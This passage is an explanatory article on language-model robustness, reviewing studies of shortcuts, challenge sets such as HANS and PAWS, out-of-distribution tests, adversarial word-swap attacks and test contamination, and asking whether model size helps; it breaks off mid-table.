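# Have larger models and newer architectures made language models robust?

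## What does it mean for a language model to be robust, and why might size help?

A language model's robustness is how well it keeps giving correct answers when its input differs from the data it was trained on or is usually tested on. Research on robustness developed in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Between 2017 and 2020, a series of NLP papers showed that models with near-human scores on standard tests failed on very easy questions. Researchers have argued since then over whether those failures were specific to the small models of the time or result from the way language models learn.

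Many of the early failures came from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, then tested them on 1,000 pairs built like this one. All four got nearly every pair wrong, although the strongest, BERT, which Google released in 2018, scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

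The models had most likely learned to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever every word of the second appears in the first. In MNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence that the second one drops ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with another simple rule about negation. Because the overlap rule is right about nine times in ten, it leaves few errors for training to correct. People do not seem to rely on overlap in this way. Linguists got 97% of a sample right, and although crowd workers got only 76%, they made mistakes about equally often whether the overlap rule gave the right answer or the wrong one.

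A rule of this kind is a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to sort them by position.

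Standard tests also cannot distinguish a model that identifies who paid whom from one that matches words. Their makers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, so both parts share the same quirks. The resulting score is in-domain accuracy, the share of right answers on test data from the same source as the training data.

### Four kinds of test

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a general definition of robustness. A model *f* learns from inputs and correct answers drawn from a distribution *D*. Testers then draw pairs (*x′*, *y′*) from a different distribution *D′*, and the model's robust accuracy is the expected share of pairs for which *f*(*x′*) = *y′*. This definition suits tasks with a fixed list of possible answers but is harder to apply to summaries or essays, because testers need a reliable way to judge whether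 two texts agree. It also doesn't specify how *D′* should differ from *D*, and researchers have settled on four main ways of choosing *D′*.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different source, genre or period than the training data. For example, a model trained on film reviews might be tested on reviews of kitchen appliances. A challenge set is a test set written to expose a particular suspected weakness. The doctor-and-actor pairs come from a challenge set called HANS. A low score on a challenge set shows that the weakness exists, but shows little about how often ordinary users would run into it.

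*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software engineering that tests a model's basic skills one by one with many simple examples. Some tests have a known answer. For example, a model should not treat "The food is not poor" as a complaint. Other tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping Cuba for Canada in a tweet to an airline. A third type makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the end of the tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive.

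Contrast sets are small groups of nearly identical examples, some of which have different right answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit existing test questions by hand, without a model to guide them. For example, in a sentence about an astronaut who followed a normal career "once she was picked", replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. Models are scored on consistency, the share of groups in which they get every example right. A model that relies on matching words will score poorly, because a small change in wording can change the answer.

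An adversarial attack searches for a change that keeps the right answer the same but makes a particular model answer wrongly. TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), finds the words whose removal most affects the model's prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Researchers usually report its attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Smaller studies of perturbations, such as typos and rewordings, make similar edits without searching for the most harmful one.

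None of these tests can prove that a model is robust. Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power." A failure proves that the model has drawn the line between answers in the wrong place, but a model that passes may still go wrong in places the testers didn't check. The same is true of the other three tests.

### Average cases and worst cases

Tests also differ in how they score several versions of one question. Average-case robustness is a model's average accuracy across the versions, and worst-case robustness is how often it gets every version right. Suppose each question comes in eleven wordings and a model gets each wording right 95% of the time. Its average accuracy is 95%, but if its errors are independent, it gets all eleven right only about 57% of the time (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57). Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the true worst-case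 figure would normally be between 57% and 95%. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, uses a worst-case measure, in which a model's score on each question is its lowest across a fixed set of edits to that question. A real attacker would adapt each edit to the model's previous answers, but that takes too many queries for a comparison this large. The "worst case" is therefore only the worst version tested, and testing more versions can lower the score but not raise it. A good average score is enough for a firm sorting a million reviews, but a spam filter also needs a good worst-case score, because spammers choose the wording that gets through.

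### What the comparisons vary

Larger, newer models differ from smaller, older ones in several ways. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Scale also includes the data and computation used in training, which tend to grow with the parameter count.

Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers, networks that interpret each word in context by weighing the other words around it. An encoder-only transformer uses the words on both sides and suits classification. A decoder-only transformer uses only the preceding words, so it can generate text one word at a time, and most chat systems are based on this design. An encoder-decoder processes the whole input with one half and generates its output with the other. The designs also differ in their pretraining, the long first phase of learning from unlabelled text. Encoder-only models usually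 learn to fill in masked words, and decoder-only models to predict the next word.

After pretraining, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task. The alternative is in-context learning, where the prompt contains instructions or examples for the task and the parameters stay fixed. The choice matters for shortcuts because fine-tuning on MNLI exposes a model to that dataset's quirks, while prompting mostly avoids this. But testers often don't know what data a prompted model was pretrained on, so they can be less sure that a "new" source is new to it. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so they use more computation on each question without necessarily being larger.

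### Why size might help, and why it might not

A model relies on a shortcut when its training examples fail to rule the shortcut out and it has nothing better to use. Pretraining on more, and more varied, text should help with both problems, which is the best reason to expect scale to help. The HANS experiments offer some support. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 examples patterned on HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI. All but one, which ignores word order, then did very well on HANS. So the models were mostly able to learn the distinctions HANS tests, but MNLI alone hadn't done enough to rule out the shortcuts. Before the retraining, BERT, the only one of the four models with large-scale pretraining, also did least badly on several kinds of example. It got 39% right on sentences with a misleading "and", while the other three were at or near zero.

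Another argument for optimism is that some of the evidence against it is outdated. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that NLP researchers, reacting against hype, routinely cite the failures of old models as if they were facts about current ones. Its main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well an answer matches the correct one. Papers kept citing that result as a limitation of deep learning in general, even though XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69 on the same altered passages, roughly halving the shortfall from a perfect score.

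Bowman also checked ten randomly chosen analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. He thought this was a missed opportunity, because better models were available and ran on nearly the same code. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

Bowman's other complaint is about test sets built by asking people to find questions that a given model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero, so the raw score doesn't measure its ability. He therefore asked anyone reporting a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers had set out to trick it or a model like it. The advice is sound, but it does not show that the newer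 models were robust, and he acknowledged that he knew of no results from the best systems of 2021 on the Jia and Liang passages.

A sceptic would expect that a larger model can fit the same shortcuts, perhaps more thoroughly. Enlarging the network does not change the 2,158 supporting pairs, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets still leave openings for shortcuts, because systematic biases survive in very large collections. A model may also have the right knowledge and fail to use it. Goldberg had earlier found that the same version of BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet after training on MNLI, it scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

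Adding training examples to correct one shortcut may teach a model another. When McCoy and colleagues added most of the HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but left out passive sentences whose conclusion does follow, BERT got every one of those wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence never supports the conclusion.

Some later results are similar. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compares ChatGPT and six open models on eleven wordings of each request, and reports that larger models do better on average but are not more robust. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that larger models within a family were less stable when the experimenters restated a problem. When they added an irrelevant but plausible alternative framing, the score of the 70-billion-parameter Hermes model dropped by 0.126 and that of the 405-billion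 one by 0.208. A less stable model can still be more accurate, though. In *Brittlebench* (2026), commercial frontier models score higher on average than open ones but lose about as much when prompts are altered.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one looks at a model's accuracy on hard inputs or at how far that accuracy falls below its score on ordinary ones. When a distracting sentence was added to SQuAD passages, the best 2017 system lost 42 points, while XLNet, which scored 89 on the original passages, lost 20. XLNet did far better than the older system on the altered passages, but its accuracy still dropped. Researchers use the term effective robustness for out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy above what a model's in-domain accuracy would predict. This helps distinguish a gain in robustness from a general improvement in accuracy.

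### Nineteen models on the field's usual tests

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024) responded to Bowman's complaint about outdated baselines by putting a range of stronger models through all four kinds of test. To find out which datasets the field was using, they recorded the training and test sets used in each of 177 papers from the main NLP conferences of 2020 to 2022. They kept the 13 training sets that appeared in at least four papers with an OOD or challenge test, which left 101 pairings of training and test data across six types of task, including NLI, sentiment classification and reading comprehension.

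They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. They trained each model three times from different random starting points, except those too large for a single graphics processor.

| Family | Design | Pretraining | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder-only | Masked words | 124M, 355M |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Encoder-only | Masked words | 184M, 435M |
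| GPT-2 | Decoder-only | Next word | 124M, 354M, 774M, 1.6B |
| OPT | Decoder-only | Next word | 125M, 331M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 12.8B |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | Masked words plus a mixture of tasks | 60M, 222M, 737M, 2.8B, 11.3B |

These models are good for studying the effect of size within a family, but less good for comparing architectures. No encoder-only model reaches half a billion parameters, and the families differ in their pretraining data, so a gap in robustness between T5 and OPT could have several causes.

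Gupta and colleagues ran the OOD and challenge tests on all 19 models. For CheckList, they used the versions fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions and to answer questions about a passage. For the adversarial tests, they ran five attacks, including TextFooler, against models trained on MNLI and on a news classification dataset, using 100 examples from each dataset. They used GPT-4 to judge whether an edit had changed the correct answer, and estimated its error rate at 10 to 20%.

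Testing on contrast sets would have required 570 separate training runs, so they instead prompted Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, using instructions and eight worked examples. They also tried Llama-2 and Tülu-2, both with 13 billion parameters. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) and challenge tests, they prompted Mistral-7B, which they chose partly because its developers reported that its instruction data left out the standard NLP training sets.

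Gupta and colleagues state the main limits of their study. They covered models that a research group can fine-tune for free on moderate hardware, which excludes proprietary systems and models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They left many tasks unexamined. Their measure of attacks also doesn't account for how much of the text an attack rewrites or how many queries it needs. The study appeared in June 2024, before reasoning models came into use, so it covers longer reasoning only through prompts that ask a model to explain its steps.

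## Do larger and newer models keep their accuracy on text from a new source?

In an out-of-distribution (OOD) comparison, researchers test a fine-tuned model on both held-out examples from its training source and data for the same task from a different source. Nobody rewrites the new examples to make them difficult, so the test resembles a company using the model on its own data. But a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned patterns that hold only in the first source, or the new examples may be harder for any model.

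### Fourteen pairings that no longer cause trouble

Gupta and colleagues treated a pairing of training and test data as largely solved if at least one of their 19 fine-tuned models scored over 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 percentage points on the new source. They allowed the 3 points because accuracy varies a little between training runs. Fourteen pairings passed, and they argue that more research on these is unlikely to teach much about robustness.

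The pairings with such a small drop seem to come from just two tasks. In the detailed results, eight are in sentiment classification, which means telling positive reviews from negative ones. These models were trained on IMDB's full-length film reviews or on SST-2, a set of single sentences about films, and they kept their accuracy on each other's data and on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon and Yelp. Another six are in NLI, but only one of these simply changes the source, from MNLI to an older collection called SNLI. The other five test models on narrow subsets of challenge sets, such as sentences with a double negative.

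The table shows some of Gupta and colleagues' results. Each row gives the model with the smallest drop for that pairing. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for reading comprehension, where they are F1 scores.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Model | In-domain | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Yelp | T5, 11.3B | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2, 124M | 90.8 | 90.2 |
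| Sentiment | Yelp | IMDB | T5, 2.8B | 98.6 | 94.8 |
| NLI | MNLI | SNLI | T5, 11.3B | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| NLI | SNLI | DNLI (dialogue) | T5, 737M | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Paraphrase | QQP | Twitter | OPT, 125M | 88.8 | 85.6 |
| Claim verification | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | OPT, 12.8B | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD | TriviaQA | OPT, 12.8B | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | OPT, 6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 |

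A model doesn't have to be large to pass. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, passed on Rotten Tomatoes, although that pairing is especially easy because SST-2's sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A more convincing case is DeBERTa, which has 184 million parameters and scored 91.4% on IMDB's long reviews and 91.1% on SST-2's single sentences.

Models did much worse on three tasks. Almost every pairing failed in claim verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, and in paraphrase identification, where it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In reading comprehension, no model, fine-tuned or prompted, scored over 90 while holding its score on a new source. Some pairings also failed in tasks where others passed. On tweets, no model trained on IMDB reviews came within 3 points of its in-domain accuracy, and models trained on SNLI lost at least 30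 points on dialogue.

Under this rule, a model can fail even though it is more accurate on the new source than a model that passes. The T5 model trained on Yelp reviews fails on IMDB with 94.8% because it started from 98.6%, while GPT-2 passes with 90.2%. A model can also avoid a drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. When Gupta and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B instead of fine-tuning it, it scored 59.9% on MNLI and 59.5% on SNLI. The 90% threshold excludes such cases but leaves their robustness undecided, since a gap might open as the model improves.

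Mistral's results also suggest that some of the reading comprehension failures come from differences between the tests. With a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on SQuAD, Mistral scored 84.0 on SQuAD and 66.9 on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google searches. Its score dropped 17 points, compared with 26 for the best fine-tuned model. So NaturalQuestions is probably harder or is scored more strictly, and fine-tuning on SQuAD may account for only part of the fine-tuned models' drop.

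### Accuracy on the old source predicts accuracy on the new one

Effective robustness is meant to deal with the problem that models start from different levels. As a formula:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-domain accuracy)

Researchers find the prediction β by plotting OOD accuracy against in-domain accuracy for many ordinary models and fitting a line to the points. They usually convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the points then lie close to a straight line.

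Suppose the fitted line is OOD log-odds = 0.8 × in-domain log-odds − 0.9. A model with 80% in-domain accuracy has in-domain log-odds of 1.39, so the line predicts OOD log-odds of 0.21, or 55% accuracy. If the model gets 62% on the new source, its effective robustness is 7 points. For a second model with 90% in-domain accuracy, the line predicts 70%. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is zero, but it is still the better choice for the new source because its accuracy there is 8 points higher.

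*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy of more than 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD, which takes its passages from Wikipedia, was the in-domain dataset. The other 15 included questions about Reddit posts, medical articles, film plots and passages from English exams in China.

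Almost all the models did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. For fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score mostly predicted the average score on the other datasets. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models were equally robust when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned them in the same way, by adding a layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. But here too, the families had different pretraining data.

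Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where the design and pretraining data stay the same, the number of parameters had little relation to effective robustness. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, didn't improve it either. Models with higher SQuAD scores generally did better on new sources, but no better than those scores would predict.

The exception was models that answered from a prompt with few or no SQuAD examples. They did much better on the other datasets than expected of fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. One explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model SQuAD's own conventions, such as how long an answer should be, which raised its score only on SQuAD. If so, the prompted models look robust partly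 because they never got this boost.

A further experiment suggests that fine-tuning itself is the cause. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 examples. The models were unusually robust after fine-tuning on only a few examples, but their effective robustness fell as the number rose. The content of the examples also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that T5 did better on several hard NLI tests when its training set was of better quality.

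### Pretraining helped more than size did

The claim that size adds little robustness dates from the early days of pretrained transformers. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and related models with the older networks they replaced. They built their tests by splitting datasets by the source of the text or by pairing similar datasets. For example, they trained BERT on the part of MNLI that comes from telephone conversations. Its accuracy was 81.4% on other telephone examples, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

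The older networks did much worse. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, scored over 35% lower on a new source, while RoBERTa scored slightly higher. But making BERT and its relative ALBERT larger did not shrink the drop in score on a new source, although larger models did have smaller drops in image recognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the pretraining data mattered more. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and a main difference between them is that RoBERTa learned from more text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The older networks used word representations called GloVe, which came from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT's pretraining used only about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the variety of the text and the pretraining task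 might also matter, but their experiments didn't separate these causes.

They also tested whether a model's confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar input. They trained classifiers on film reviews and then gave them unrelated text, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and space. The older networks were often more confident about the unrelated text than about film reviews. The transformers' confidence always distinguished the two kinds of text better than chance, but not cleanly.

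BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, extends these comparisons to other tasks with deliberately harder tests. It covers sentiment, toxic comments, NLI, reading comprehension and picking out names in text, with one large in-domain dataset and three OOD datasets per task, 20 in total (*Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that OOD performance on BOSS correlates positively with in-domain performance, and that fine-tuning improves the OOD robustness of models for a specific domain.

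That agrees with the question-answering results, but each new source needs its own prediction. In the NLI results of Gupta and colleagues, models with in-domain accuracy a little above 91% got 90% right when the new source was SNLI, but only 60% when it was dialogue. In-domain accuracy helps to rank models on a given source, but developers can't use it to predict how hard that source will be.

### What counts as new to a model that has read the web?

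Testers often can't tell whether a source is new to a prompted model, because developers of chat systems rarely publish their training data. That data may include film reviews, medical notes, exam papers and the test sets themselves. Some studies don't try to check. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states that it assumes its out-of-distribution test sets are outside the models' training distribution.

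A model trained on most of the web may have learned from many texts like those in the test. Its high score will then carry over to similar texts, but the test no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar ones. The model may instead have seen the test questions along with their answers, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new questions, even ones from the same source.

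One way to avoid leaked answers is to use tests newer than the training data. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) chose two datasets released in 2022 because ChatGPT's training data ran to 2021. One consists of product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. In the other, the model must choose a diagnosis from a list of 50 diseases. They called these datasets "out-of-example" because ChatGPT had surely read other product reviews and medical texts. They argued that the tests were still useful because language and topics change over time.

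Without fine-tuning on either task, ChatGPT and DeBERTa both had an F1 score of 60.6 on the reviews. DeBERTa, which had already been fine-tuned for NLI, has only 435 million parameters. BLOOM, with 176 billion, scored 28.0. On the diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2 and BLOOM 0.1, while random guessing would score 4.0. Model size alone was clearly a poor guide to performance. But Wang and colleagues used only 331 reviews and 100 diagnoses, and some of the generative models may have scored lower because they weren't restricted to the permitted labels and answered in the wrong form.

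Tests like these also stop being useful over time, because developers may include public datasets in the training data of later models. Flipkart reviews from 2022, for example, can't serve as new text for a model with training data from 2025. Researchers can keep writing new tests or keep a test private, but then they can't easily compare new models with old ones on the same questions.

### How much does leakage help?

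Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of deliberately leaking a test into training data. They pretrained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which consists of competition math problems. Then they asked the models to write out solutions to those problems.

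With up to about ten copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak normally would. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so leakage can exaggerate the benefit of size.

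The gains came from memorising the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to nearly zero at every level of contamination. Making the models' choice of words more random also exposed the memorisation, cutting scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

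Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate how well models that had never seen the test could predict its text with unlimited computation. Almost all the models that had seen a single copy did better than that limit. So leakage can affect a model's predictions well before it affects its score, and a normal-looking score doesn't prove that a test hasn't leaked.

These models were too small to solve MATH problems they hadn't seen in training, so the experiment can't show whether leakage helps a capable model in subtler ways, such as by teaching it useful methods. The results suggest that a few copies of test problems in the training data would be a smaller problem for large models than one might fear, especially since further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

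### Taking the familiar answer away

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can still change a question so that the model can't answer it from memory. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". This new option is correct but has no connection to the question's subject, so a model has to reject each of the other options to find it.

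The test used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a widely used public test of school and professional knowledge, and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 86% to 40% on the English version of MMLU, a loss of 46 points, or 53% of its original score.

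Newer OpenAI models kept more of their accuracy than older ones. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 86% of its accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo 37%, GPT-4o 31% and o3-mini, a reasoning model, 27%. Larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost 59% and the 70-billion one 62%, while the smaller Mixtral model lost 57% and the larger 78%. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, lost the least, at 17%.

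Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models rely heavily on recall. The greater loss on the public test fits that view, but the difference is small, and models still lost half their accuracy on questions they could not have memorised. If models had memorised the original wording, the change should also have hurt them less in translation, but the average loss was slightly larger in translation for both tests.

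A tendency to avoid the new option, "none of the others", probably explains part of the loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% right on the altered MMLU questions, most of which have four options, so guessing would have got about 25%. Failing to remember an answer can't push a model that far below chance. As Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out, "none of the others" is usually wrong in real exams, and models may have learned to avoid it. This shortcut is a weakness, but it is different from having memorised the test.

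### When the users change

Standard datasets stand in for the requests that users send to a deployed system. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such requests directly with WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the English requests and sorted them by date, type of user and place. They defined user types by when a person first appeared in the data and how often that person sent requests.

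They used these groups to build 192 settings in which a model learns from one group and then serves another. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each setting they also trained an "oracle", a copy of the same base model that learned from the group it would serve, but not from the test requests. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to 100 requests.

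Models that had learned from a different group lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure is how often the oracle gave the better answer, not how far accuracy fell, because a slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does. The loss rate also differed greatly between kinds of shift.

| What changed | Settings | Similarity of requests | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
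| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity figures come from MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and scores them near 1 when they are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

Models trained on older data lost to the oracle only somewhat more often than they beat it. But the oracle in these settings was trained on all the months up to the test, including those the other model had learned from, so the two shared much more training data than in the other settings. Models did worse as the delay between training and test grew, and later requests tended to be longer and to contain more detailed instructions about format.

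The results for users and places are more dramatic and harder to explain. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different months, yet the models lost accuracy about twice as often across user types as across months, so the shift that MAUVE measures can't be the only cause. Language may partly explain the differences between places, since one of the sample requests from Paris is in French even though Seegmiller and Preum had restricted the data to English.

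Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters didn't help. The smaller model lost 44% of comparisons when the time changed and 88% when the type of user changed, while the larger one lost 45% and 89%. The test covers only that one doubling, and each model learned from a narrow group, with about 10,000 requests for a type of user and 5,000 for a place. A general chat system learns from a much wider mix of people, so it would seldom meet requests so different from its training data. The results apply more directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' requests and then offers it to everyone else.

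## Do challenge sets that broke older models still break newer ones?

The writers of a challenge set choose examples they expect models to get wrong, whereas text from a new source may just happen to be difficult. Fine-tuned models do worst on challenge sets. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, every pairing of training and test data with accuracy below 44% used one. Research in this area often uses HANS and ANLI for NLI, PAWS for paraphrase identification and AddSent for reading comprehension.

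### How the four sets work

HANS, the source of the doctor-and-actor pairs, contains 30,000 sentence pairs, made by filling templates with different words and divided equally into three parts. In the "lexical overlap" part, every word of the second sentence appears somewhere in the first. In the "subsequence" part, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", although the doctor danced, not the actor. In the "constituent" part, the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as "the artist slept" is in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "follows" scores 50%.

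PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A model that only counts shared words would label almost every pair a paraphrase. A program swapped words within sentences, and machine translation into another language and back produced rewordings. People then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same. One version, PAWS-QQP, uses questions from QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora.

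Jia and Liang used a set called AddSent to get their results on SQuAD. To build it, they changed the key words of a question about a passage, invented a matching wrong answer and added the resulting statement to the passage. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII (John Elway). The added sentence says that a Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This does not contradict the right answer, but a model that looks for the sentence most similar to the question may answer "Jeff Dean". AddSent uses the most harmful of several candidate sentences, while a milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

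For each ANLI example, a writer saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote statements until a model misjudged one. Other people then checked that the target answer was right. There were three rounds, the first against BERT and the later ones against stronger models based on RoBERTa. Many of the examples need background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, describe one that requires calculating when an American football player's career ended from other details in the passage.

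Bowman's warning about tests that target a particular model applies to ANLI. Its writers looked for statements that fooled BERT or RoBERTa, so a low score from either model is weak evidence of its general ability. Scores from models that weren't used to create the test are more informative.

### Which sets have fine-tuned models solved?

Gupta and colleagues looked only at models that scored at least 85% in-domain, since a developer might deploy those. The table gives the best score any of these models reached on each set. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for AddSent and AddOneSent, which use F1.

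| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Change from in-domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB contrast set, edited reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | −0.3 |
| Breaking NLI | NLI | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | NLI | 98.9 | +6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | NLI | 71.2 | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | NLI | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | NLI | 66.0 | −26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | NLI | 53.5 | −38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | NLI | 49.6 | −42.5 |
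| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase | 50.9 | −42.2 |
| AddOneSent | Reading comprehension | 85.0 | −8.8 |
| AddSent | Reading comprehension | 84.1 | −9.7 |

The sentiment sets and Breaking NLI, which tests whether a model understands the effect of changing a single word, are largely solved. Models of several designs and sizes pass Breaking NLI, so solving it did not take an especially large model.

AddSent has become much easier for models but still causes errors. The distracting sentence lowered scores by 42 points in 2017, by 20 for XLNet, and by about 10 for the best model in this study. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large for differences in method to explain.

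On PAWS-QQP, the best model did no better than a coin toss, even though it scored 93% on ordinary question pairs from QQP. Two parts of HANS are also harder for these models than a score of 70% suggests. A model that recognises every pair where the second sentence follows needs to get only about 40% of the other pairs right to reach 70%. That is still a clear improvement on BERT, which got nearly all of those other pairs wrong. (Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which doesn't fit their figures for its three parts. Those imply a maximum of about 80%.)

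### Fine-tuning raised one score and lowered another

The models in that comparison had at most 13 billion parameters, and all were fine-tuned on the task. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared older encoder-only models with three commercial language models: GPT-4o-mini, Command R and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They trained the encoders on all 550,000 examples in SNLI and fine-tuned the language models on only 10,000 of them. They averaged the language models' results over five training runs.

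They then tested every model on eleven other NLI test sets. They classed six as hard because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them. These are the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, COPA-NLI (which tests whether one event is a more likely cause or effect than another), and a set about implied meanings. The five easier sets include MNLI and a set of science questions.

| Model | How it learned the task | SNLI | Hard sets | Easier sets |
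|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| Command R | 10,000 examples | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
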